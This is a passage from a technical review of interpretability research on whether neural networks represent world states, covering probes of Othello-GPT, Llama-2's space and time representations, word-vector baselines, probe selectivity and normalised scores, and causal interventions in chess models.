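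This does not make the representation nonlinear, because once the probe's weights are fixed, each score $\ell_{s,c}$ is still a weighted sum of the activations. The equivalent linear directions can be calculated from the weights, and they closely match the linear probes that Lee and colleagues trained separately. The match is guaranteed when the square vectors have the full 64 dimensions, because the new probe can rearrange the old one, but it stays high with fewer dimensions, which is more informative. Edits based on the new probe bring the move errors close to zero, even when they change several squares at once, but edits with ordinary linear directions do too. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and labels separately, and their results don't require it to.

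### Several sets of rules in one network

The networks so far each learned a single game, and they might represent the board linearly only because they had nothing else to represent. *MetaOthello* tests this by training networks on games from two sets of rules at once. In a variant called NoMidFlip, a player flips only the discs at the two ends of an outflanked line. In DelFlank, the player removes outflanked discs from the board and may place a disc next to any disc of their own. Iago has the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambles which token stands for which square.

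Linear probes with relative labels recover the board in all of these games, though somewhat less accurately in mixed networks than in networks trained on one game. In the network trained on Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games are nearly identical in the early and late layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. In the network trained on Othello and DelFlank, the similarity is only about 0.67. Yet in both mixed networks, adding a direction from the Othello probe changes the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as adding one from that game's own probe.

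The Othello directions and the Iago directions have a similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. The best possible rotation raises it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after their own best rotation. Applying a single rotation to the network's activations on an Othello game, after any layer but the last, also makes it predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. So the network represents both boards in the same linear format, but a probe trained on one game would presumably find almost nothing of the other's board without the rotation.

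The same list of moves can be legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla, Hall and Lovato found that the probe directions for the two games differ most on the squares where the boards most often disagree. A linear probe could also identify the likely game with about 90% accuracy from layer 5 onwards. They traced this feature to a short path through layers 4 and 5, and edited the feature on move lists that were legal in both games. Without the edit, Othello moves received 48% of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in exactly one of the two games. Pushing the feature in one direction raised this share to 68%, and pushing it in the other cut it to 1%.

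A random DelFlank game is almost never a legal Othello game beyond about twelve moves. On longer lists of moves that are legal in both games, the DelFlank probe at layer 5 gets only 67% of squares right, while the Othello probe gets about 99%. Chawla, Hall and Lovato take this to mean that the network treats the game as Othello and its representation of the DelFlank board degrades. Pushing layer 2 towards DelFlank raises the DelFlank probe's score to 77%, which supports their interpretation. But they acknowledge that linear probes could miss nonlinear structure, so some trace of the DelFlank board could remain despite the low score.

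### Looking for the board without labels

A sparse autoencoder seems to avoid the labels problem. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. If the sequence model represents "D4 is mine" along a direction, we might find that direction in the dictionary without having thought of "mine" beforehand.

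Sparse autoencoders have had mixed success at recovering the board state from Othello-GPT. An early attempt by Robert Huben and colleagues in 2024 reported finding only 9 of 180 board-state features. Cao and colleagues cite that report, together with later work, as showing that sparse autoencoders recover board states. Nine features is weak evidence for that claim, but Cao and colleagues also decode the board from autoencoders themselves. Their main experiment suggests that the type of autoencoder matters. They tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the activations shift between one move and the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, the method scores the illegal one higher about 68% of the time when it uses the activations directly, and about 75% of the time with the best of eight types of autoencoder. Only some of the eight types improve on the activations.

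So these dictionaries capture some information about the game state, but researchers still need to know what to look for. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because an autoencoder, like an ordinary linear probe, treats its directions as an unstructured collection, and some of those directions may correspond to combinations of parts, such as a square together with its contents.

### What depends on the answer

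A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a fact, because the network might store the fact nonlinearly or the researchers might have probed for the wrong fact. Researchers who used only linear probes with colour labels on Othello-GPT would have seen a score of 75%, and might well have concluded that the network represents which squares are filled but not whose discs are on them. The network held that information in linear form all along, but the score could not have shown them that different labels would reveal it.

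The nonlinear probe allowed a different error. It found a real board state, but it probably calculated colour itself from ownership and turn, so researchers credited the network with a form of representation it didn't have. The error was mild here because the probe added only one multiplication per square. A larger probe can compute more, and in the extreme case that worried Mitchell, it computes the whole board. Success with a linear probe is therefore stronger evidence about the network than success with a nonlinear one, which needs the support of interventions.

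Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on which quantity the probe targets. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. A linear probe could recover the squared distance from that neuron, but not the distance itself. Newton's law uses the squared distance, so this may be the more natural quantity for the network to represent. Almost any representation would count as linear if we could redefine the target freely, so the new target has to be simple in its own right and the network has to use it. "Mine" and "theirs" are simple, and the edits with a single vector are good evidence that the network uses them.

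## Do language models trained on text represent space and time?

Othello-GPT's training data consists entirely of moves on one board, whereas a language model's training text covers almost everything, with mentions of places and dates scattered through it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from such a model. They found that linear probes could read a city's latitude and longitude, or the year a person died, from the activations for the name alone. Later work has reproduced the result, and the remaining dispute is whether the model has something like a map or only a record of which words tend to appear together.

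### Reading coordinates from a name

The study, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, used Meta's Llama-2 language models, which have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the models and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token is the first position that can reflect the whole name.

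A coordinate is a number and not a class, so the probe is a regression. If each row of $A$ holds the activations for one name and each row of $Y$ its true coordinates or date, the probe's weights are

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W \|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to memorise its training examples. This method is called ridge regression. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for, measured on names outside the probe's training set. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

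| Dataset | Names | Target | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
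| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Larger models score higher on every dataset, and scores rise through the first half of the layers and then level off. Scores are much lower for New York than for the other datasets, probably because most of its entries are obscure schools, churches and bridges. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units improved $R^2$ by at most about 0.02 and sometimes lowered it, so there is no gap between linear and nonlinear probes like the one that colour labels produced in Othello-GPT.

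Putting "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place name made almost no difference to the probes' scores, so the probes don't depend on a question about location. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less. For headlines, probing a full stop added at the end worked better than probing the last word, perhaps because the model summarizes the sentence there.

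### Countries or coordinates?

Suppose the model has no coordinates, only a separate feature for each country, such as "is in France" or "is in Peru". A linear probe could weight each country's feature by that country's average latitude and add up the results. The probe would put every French town in the middle of France and still score very well. The layout of the countries would then come from the probe's training labels, not from the model.

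Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem and tested for it by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. A probe trained without French places can't have learned a weight for the French feature. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. This error is 0 at best and 0.5 by chance. For the 70B model, it rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. For places in New York, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance, when their borough was left out. For historical figures, it rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 when their century was left out.

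When a country was left out of the probes' training data, the probes tended to put it in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into ours. They acknowledge that features for larger regions could give the same result. For example, a probe that had learned a weight for a "Scandinavia" feature from Sweden and Norway would do reasonably well on Denmark.

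Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, shows that information about countries alone can produce a high score for location. He reran the analysis on the same places and historical figures with Llama-2-7B and with Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model. A predictor that was given only each place's true country, and always guessed that country's average position, reached an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above the scores for either model. Predicting year of death from the century alone gave an $R^2$ of 1.00 after rounding. A model could therefore score even 0.9 for location without representing anything finer than countries.

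To test whether the probes could distinguish locations within a country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true positions, then correlated the remainders. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For dates within the same century, the correlation was only 0.12, so any timeline these probes recover is accurate to roughly a century.

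These within-country figures probably understate how well the model represents location within a country. Barenholtz removed the part of Llama's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe was presumably less accurate within countries because it was fitted mainly to the large differences between them. So Llama-2-7B seems to represent roughly where places lie within their countries, although this adds little to the overall score.

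When whole continents were held out, every representation Barenholtz tried, including Llama-2-7B's, did worse on them than guessing their average position would have. This is a harsher test than holding out countries, because a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training range, and a small error in the direction it has learned becomes a very large one on the map. I would put more weight on the results for held-out countries, where the task is closer to filling a gap between known places.

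### What static word vectors already contain

Barenholtz's main challenge uses static word vectors instead of a language model. A static word vector is a list of numbers that an algorithm computes once for each word, based on how often the word appears near other words in a large body of text, so "Paris" has the same vector in every sentence. Barenholtz took three standard sets of 300-entry vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), averaged the vectors of the words in each name, and trained ridge probes on the averages, using Gurnee and Tegmark's split into training and test names. The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death.

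An averaged vector doesn't distinguish between places or people with the same name, such as different Springfields or Henrys. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. The table compares the representations on the places and people that have a Wikipedia2Vec article vector.

| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, km | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, years |
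|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Barenholtz concludes that a good probe score alone cannot distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, though he doesn't claim that language models lack world models. He also points out that comparing the article vectors with a language model isn't fair, because the vectors come with each entity already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place dataset. They show only that fixed associations are enough for most of the score once someone has supplied the right referent. Their score is therefore a good baseline that a real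 finding should have to beat.

Llama-2-7B does beat the article vectors on places, and by more than the difference in $R^2$ suggests. Half its predictions fall within 758 km of the true position, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. Pythia's median error is also half that of the article vectors, although the two match on $R^2$. Because $R^2$ squares the errors, a few places put on the wrong continent can keep it low even when most predictions are much closer. On year of death, though, the article vectors and Llama-2-7B are statistically indistinguishable by $R^2$. Barenholtz didn't test the 70B model, for which Gurnee and Tegmark reported their best results.

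The static probes may be using associations between place names and regional words. Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors lie closer to the names of places farther east or west. The eastern words included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the western ones included "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words refers to longitude, but their closeness to place names correlated with the places' longitude at up to 0.45.

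Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) also find this kind of order without training a probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, they subtract the output vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones, and rank the remaining texts along the resulting direction. This recovers a meaningful chronological order for State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019, and a similar method recovers geographic order. With so few examples, the method has little room to memorise a map, so the order must already be in the vectors. But speeches from different decades also use different words, so the result fits Barenholtz's explanation as well as it fits Gurnee and Tegmark's.

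### How co-occurrence produces a map

It may seem odd that counting neighbouring words should produce anything with the shape of a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why it does. Their starting point is that words for nearby times or places appear together more often, and that the frequency depends mostly on the distance between them. If $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of two words, $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which they appear close together, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their positions in time or space, then

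$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,C(\mathrm{dist}(x_i,x_j)).$$

January and March should then co-occur about as strongly as June and August, after adjusting for how common each word is. Karkada and colleagues found that this pattern describes months and historical years well in real text.

Algorithms such as Word2Vec learn only from how often words appear together. They fit vectors whose dot products approximate an association score, $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, which is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. If the score depends only on distance, the dot products must too, which restricts how the vectors can be arranged.

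For example, suppose the four seasons are scored in pairs, with 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Vectors with these scores as their dot products can be made by placing spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), then giving all four a shared extra component that adds 1 to every dot product. Spring and summer then have a dot product of 0 + 1 = 1, and spring and autumn have −1 + 1 = 0. The vectors lie on a circle in the order of the year, although the scores only compare pairs of seasons.

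With more words, the same reasoning gives waves. A table whose entries depend only on distance around a loop always breaks down into sines and cosines, so the vector for a word at position $x$ has the form

$$w(x)=\big(a_1\cos k_1x,\;a_1\sin k_1x,\;a_2\cos k_2x,\;a_2\sin k_2x,\;\dots\big),$$

apart from a constant factor. If association falls off exponentially with distance, the size of each wave is $a_n=\sqrt{2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2k_n^2)}$, where $\sigma$ sets how slowly it falls off. The faster waves, with larger $k_n$, are therefore smaller. The slowest pair puts the months on a circle, and the faster ones add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. For the American states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the country.

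A linear probe can recover position by adding these waves, much as a Fourier series approximates a straight ramp. With $r$ components and $D$ dimensions of space or time, the squared error falls about as $r^{-1/D}$. The first few waves are enough for a rough position, but fine detail depends on many small ones. This fits Barenholtz's finding that probes do well at the level of countries and centuries but much worse within them. It also suggests that a map learned this way would be blurred rather than absent.

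Karkada and colleagues prove these results for word vectors, not for transformers, but they find similar shapes inside language models. When they deleted all the co-occurrences between month names from the Wikipedia table and recomputed the vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the time of year. "Ski" appears more with "December" and "beach" more with "August", so the order of the months can be rebuilt from words like these. The order of the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, can't be rebuilt this way.

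In this result, the vectors reflect a hidden variable, the season, that helps explain the use of many words at once. They therefore capture more than which month names appear together, so attributing them to "mere co-occurrence" is less dismissive than it sounds.

### Does the model use the map?

A person can draw a decent map using only a table of driving times between towns, and the result is still a map even though it came from a table. Similarly, a language model may learn geography from co-occurrence and still learn more than the co-occurrences themselves. Barenholtz's baseline doesn't settle whether this happens, and he leaves causal evidence outside its scope. The reply depends on whether the rest of the network uses the representation.

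Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence that language models represent space and time. They searched for individual neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found several whose activity follows location or date for all the kinds of entity in their datasets. One neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts stating that a famous work "was written in 19", set the neuron to a series of values, and recorded the probabilities of the next token. Changing this one neuron changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

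They also set single neurons to zero and looked for the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, these included sentences about Mount Etna and Mount Elbrus in which the next word was "Europe". For another, most described a climate. For another time neuron, seven of the ten worst passages mention a year between 1991 and 1993 and nearly all are about pop or country music, so the neuron may represent early-nineties music more than dates in general.

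These neurons therefore affect the model's output, at least in some contexts, but the tests are much narrower than the Othello edits. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't shift a city along the longitude direction and check whether the model then gave it a different time zone and different neighbours. Such a result would show that the model uses the map to work out other facts. Karkada and colleagues cite other studies in which language models do use such shapes, for example wave-like representations for sums such as "five months after November". For geography, the evidence that the model uses its map is still suggestive but incomplete.

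### Filling gaps in a city

A map is also useful for places that nobody has described. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can generalize to new locations. They used descriptions of surroundings, such as "five-minute walk from the beach", from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. They divided each city into a grid, withheld a fifth of the cells, and trained three language models on the rest to produce a description from a location. They then scored how similar the models' descriptions were to the real ones.

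Before this training, the models did about as well as descriptions drawn at random from the dataset. Chu and colleagues infer that the models knew little about these cities at that scale. The low New York scores make this plausible, but the random descriptions were real Airbnb phrases, and having the right style may have raised their scores.

The trained models described the withheld cells slightly better than a method that copies the descriptions of the four nearest known locations. In Los Angeles, copying scored 0.521. Models given the coordinates as text scored 0.533 to 0.542, and models given them as a continuous numerical code, with similar values for nearby locations, scored 0.543 to 0.552. The order was the same in London. But for locations seen in training, text coordinates did best overall. An exact string of digits works well for looking up a memorised description, but two nearby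 points can have quite different digits.

These gains are small, and the withheld cells are only about half a kilometre across in Los Angeles and a little over a kilometre in London. Filling small gaps in a city the models were trained on is far easier than placing an unseen continent. The models also learned from explicit pairs of locations and descriptions, so the experiment shows that a language model can learn a spatial pattern that extends beyond its examples, but is only weak evidence that ordinary training on text produces one.

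### Where Paris is and where the cup is

The location of Paris doesn't change during a conversation, so a model can learn it once, store it in its weights and bring it into the activations whenever the name appears. The colour of a disc on an Othello board can change during a game, so the network has to work it out from the sequence it is reading. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their maps and timelines as ingredients of a dynamic causal world model, not as the model itself.

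Acting in a situation requires information that is updated as the situation changes. A kitchen robot can use general knowledge about cups, but to pick up a particular cup it needs that cup's current location, even after someone has moved it.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) come closer to this by probing for arrangements that exist only in the prompt. They gave a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. That isn't surprising by itself, since the probe may simply detect the word "above" in the prompt.

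Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to three dimensions and found that "left" and "right" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and that the sum of "above" and "right" closely matched "diagonally above and right". Across four such diagonals in a plane, the average angle between the sum and the diagonal's actual direction was 6 degrees. But in the full activations it was 67 degrees, so this arrangement occupies a small part of what the model represents, and the choice of dimensions may account for some of its regularity.

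They then added a direction to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was, and checked whether the answer named the new relation. This worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", in 79% of cases for "right", in 62% for "in front", and in 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, worked least often.

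Even the successes are weaker evidence than the edits to Othello-GPT, which changed the moves the network predicted. Here, the edit adds a direction for "above" and the test is whether the model then outputs "above". The edit might move the object in the model's representation of the scene, or it might only make the word more likely. It would help to ask a question whose answer follows from the new position without naming it, such as what would get wet if the cup leaked.

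Tehenan and colleagues also studied only static scenes and left movement for future work. However, Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2021 study by Belinda Li and colleagues, which found that linear probes can read out the properties and relations of entities as they change over the course of a text. This is more like tracking an Othello board, because the right answer depends on how much of the text the model has read. Probing for a fixed fact, such as the longitude of Paris, doesn't test whether a model can track these changes.

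## How much does a high probe score show?

When a linear probe gets 99% of an Othello board right, weighted sums of the network's activations are enough to work out nearly all of the board. This alone doesn't show that the network represents the board and uses it to choose moves. The probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples, with little help from the network. The input may already contain the answer, as when a place name includes the name of its state. Or the network may hold the information and never use it.

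### When the probe does the work

If the activations keep everything that was in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Melanie Mitchell raises a version of this problem with the nonlinear Othello probes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure it. The paper tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, every word in the vocabulary got a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo's training didn't teach it these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

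| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task, but it can memorise almost anything. It also often labels "Systems" as a plural name in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the correct label is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detects "name" and "plural" separately and combines them itself, much as the nonlinear Othello probe seems to have combined ownership and turn.

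An older remedy is to probe an untrained network as well, as Li and colleagues did for Othello. The two remedies can lead to different conclusions. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, which suggests that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But on random labels, the probe scored about ten points lower on that layer than on the untrained network. Individual words are harder to recognise from that layer, so the probe must have relied on something else to get the real labels right.

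The same comparison shows that performance on random labels depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this as an objection to control tasks. Its prompt-based probing method learned random labels with 74% accuracy, although other tests had suggested that the method itself adds little. Selectivity is therefore only a rough guide to how much a probe can memorise.

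Comparing a probe's score with its score on a control task also doesn't help much when the input gives the answer away. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applies control tasks to geography by shuffling the coordinates among the examples. This breaks the link between the word "Iowa" and Iowa's location, so a probe that relies only on "Iowa" in "Iowa's Dallas County" would do well on the real task and badly on the control, which would make it look highly selective. In cases like this one, high selectivity is weaker evidence that the representation encodes the property than a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes it to be.

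A better control preserves the cue that the probe may be relying on. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, so position still predicts the labels. All 50 probes in the main results outperform their controls.

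### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, builds the easy cues into the score. One first chooses some simple information from the input, such as the spelling of a name. The floor is the best score attainable from that information alone, and the ceiling is the best score attainable from the whole input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score $U$ is the share of it that the probe recovers:

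$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

A probe scores 0 if it does no better than a predictor given only the simple information, and 1 if it does as well as the input allows. To estimate the performance that counts as 0, Garg trains several linear and nonlinear predictors on the simple information and keeps the one that does best on validation data.

The ceiling matters because some inputs reveal less than others. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies, then tested them on data where the individual studies were noisier. The $R^2$ of a probe for one intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower $R^2$ isn't evidence that the representation got worse.

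The highest possible probe score for Othello is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg ran the original Othello-GPT on 1,000 random games and computed three baseline scores, each using more information than the last but none simulating how discs flip.

| Information behind the floor | Floor | $U$, linear probe, colour | $U$, nonlinear probe, colour | $U$, linear probe, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
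| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 (relative: 0.81) | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

With colour labels, the linear probe scores 0.74, so its result against the highest floor is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. With relative labels, it scores 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which gives 0.92 using Garg's unrounded figures (the rounded ones here would give 0.95).

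The value is negative partly because the floor's predictor was nonlinear while the probe was linear. When both are linear, it shrinks to −0.07. Another of Garg's checks avoids this mismatch by giving a single linear probe both the placement information and the activations. Adding the activations changes accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767 for colour, but raises it from 0.808 to 0.989 for relative labels. So the linear colour probe recovers nothing beyond who placed each disc, while the relative probe recovers most of the information that flips add.

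A comparison with the untrained network could not have shown this. Li and colleagues' linear colour probes did slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, but a record of who placed each disc would be enough to explain that gain, even without a learned board. Garg's two linear results come from the same network, so the low $U$ reflects the colour labels rather than the lack of a learned board.

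The result also depends on the floor, as the linear colour column shows. Against the lowest floor, that probe seems to recover a third of the headroom. A floor that predicted flips, perhaps from the discs around a square, would be higher than any in the table and would lower all the values. The highest of the three floors seems right for the claim that Othello-GPT tracks flips, because the part of a score above it depends on flips. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several when no single choice is obvious.

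### How much a name gives away

For Gurnee and Tegmark's places and dates, Garg computed the floor by predicting them from the spelling of each name, using counts of two- to four-character strings. The ceiling is unknown here, so he set it to 1, which can only lower a positive $U$. A better spelling-based predictor would raise the floor and also lower $U$, so the values are approximate.

| Dataset | Spelling floor ($R^2$) | $U$, Llama-2 7B | $U$, Llama-2 70B |
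|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| New York Times headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The spelling of a place's name is a surprisingly good guide to where in the world it is, but the probes still recover 63% to 77% of the headroom for places worldwide and in the United States. For New York City, neither model's score is clearly above the floor. The larger model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's 95% confidence interval, 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's score is below that interval. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, which a probe could be relying on.

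A spelling floor tests whether the model adds anything beyond the letters of a name, but not whether it adds anything beyond word associations. If the floor were instead the static article vectors from Barenholtz's comparison, which reach an $R^2$ of 0.79, Llama-2-7B's share of the headroom would fall well below 0.70.

Garg's other cases show how much a probe's score can depend on the data. Yida Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Word and letter counts from the same conversations predict these attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the text was full of clues. The probe result therefore can't show whether the chat model has a picture of its user.

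Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's 2023 probes for whether a statement is true are more convincing. A predictor trained only on the wording of statements about which of two numbers is larger gets 97% to 99% of such statements right. But it does no better than chance on statements about Spanish translations, while the published probes, trained on the same number statements, get 97% of the translation statements right. Testing a probe on data where the cues it could have used in training no longer work is probably the simplest safeguard, and it doesn't require listing the cues in advance.

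### Reading and writing

A high $U$ doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds, and Garg's method isn't meant to test this. Testing that requires intervening on the network. The edits to Othello-GPT passed this test, but those to the one-layer Othello networks failed it.

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (the journal *AI*, 2026), Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar examined how well such edits work in chess. They trained a 12-layer transformer on the moves of 94 million online games, and linear probes to read which piece stands on each square. For each test, they took the square to which the network gave the highest probability as its next token. They then subtracted the probe's direction for the piece on that square, as if removing the piece from the board. The score is the total probability the network then gives to tokens that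 are legal without the piece.

| Edit | Probability on tokens legal without the piece |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Directions from sparse autoencoders | about 41% |
| Directions from linear probes | 88.8% |

The abstract reports the 41% as the result of the autoencoder edits, but the network gets the same score with no edit. The network typically gives about 60% of its probability to its most likely move, and most of the rest goes to moves that stay legal when the piece making that move is removed. An intervention therefore needs a baseline, just as a probe does. The linear edits close about four-fifths of the gap between the 41.0% baseline and a ceiling of 99.7%, the probability that the network gives to legal moves in ordinary play.

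The direction of the edit matters more than its size. Random vectors of the same length left the network's first choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, while the probe's vectors did so in 0.05%. But much weaker edits did almost nothing, and much stronger ones produced nonsense.

This main test is more lenient than the one for Othello. An edit that only discouraged the network from naming the chosen square would also score well, because most of the remaining probability was already on legal moves. One example in the study is harder to explain that way. After White's pawn goes to e4 and Black's to d5, the network gives 76% probability to a capture by the e4 pawn. Davis and colleagues edited only Black's pawns, moving one from d5 back to d7 and another from e7 to e5, where it blocks White's pawn. The network then gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving a different white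 pawn. The edit never touched the e4 square, so the network must have changed White's move by using something like the rules of chess. It would be good to run this kind of test on thousands of positions.

A failed edit is only weak evidence that a network doesn't use a board. Edits along the autoencoder directions had no practical effect, even though the linear directions steered the same network well. Davis and colleagues also point out that a probe can only find or edit concepts that someone has named beforehand. Naming them is easy in chess and much harder in ordinary language.

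### The right answer by the wrong route

A successful edit can mislead too, because it may put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how this can happen with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$, and an experimenter combines the first coordinate of the point $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$. The resulting point, $(r,r)$, is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, which puts it outside the circle. The researchers found that several common kinds of intervention also produce activations outside the natural range.

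Many departures are harmless because they don't affect what the later layers compute. The dangerous ones activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a network sorts inputs into classes A and B by adding up three units, and a positive total means A. On natural inputs, only the first two units respond. Adding the average difference between the classes to one B input changes the answer to A, but the whole total comes from the third unit, so the edit doesn't show how the network normally recognises A.

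Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, inactive on every test prompt, and ran 1.4 million interventions on choices such as "he" or "she" and "is" or "are". By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions depended on them. The usual check measures how far the edited activations lie from natural ones, and on the pronoun task it identified those successes worse than chance. Checking whether later neurons leave their normal range worked much better, but became unreliable when the pathway kept each neuron within that range.

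This weakens the common reassurance that edited activations stay close to the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that its edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and stayed within the natural range of variation. It also reports that the edits had their effect at only one token position, even though they shifted activations about as much at others. These findings are good evidence that the edits didn't disrupt the model in general, but they don't rule out a hidden pathway.

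In models without planted pathways, the problem seems less common. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia relied on later neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successful interventions on one task did. Those interventions came from a method that searches for any edit that produces the desired answer, and the experimenters had barred it from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. Such a search will naturally find a hidden pathway if there is one.

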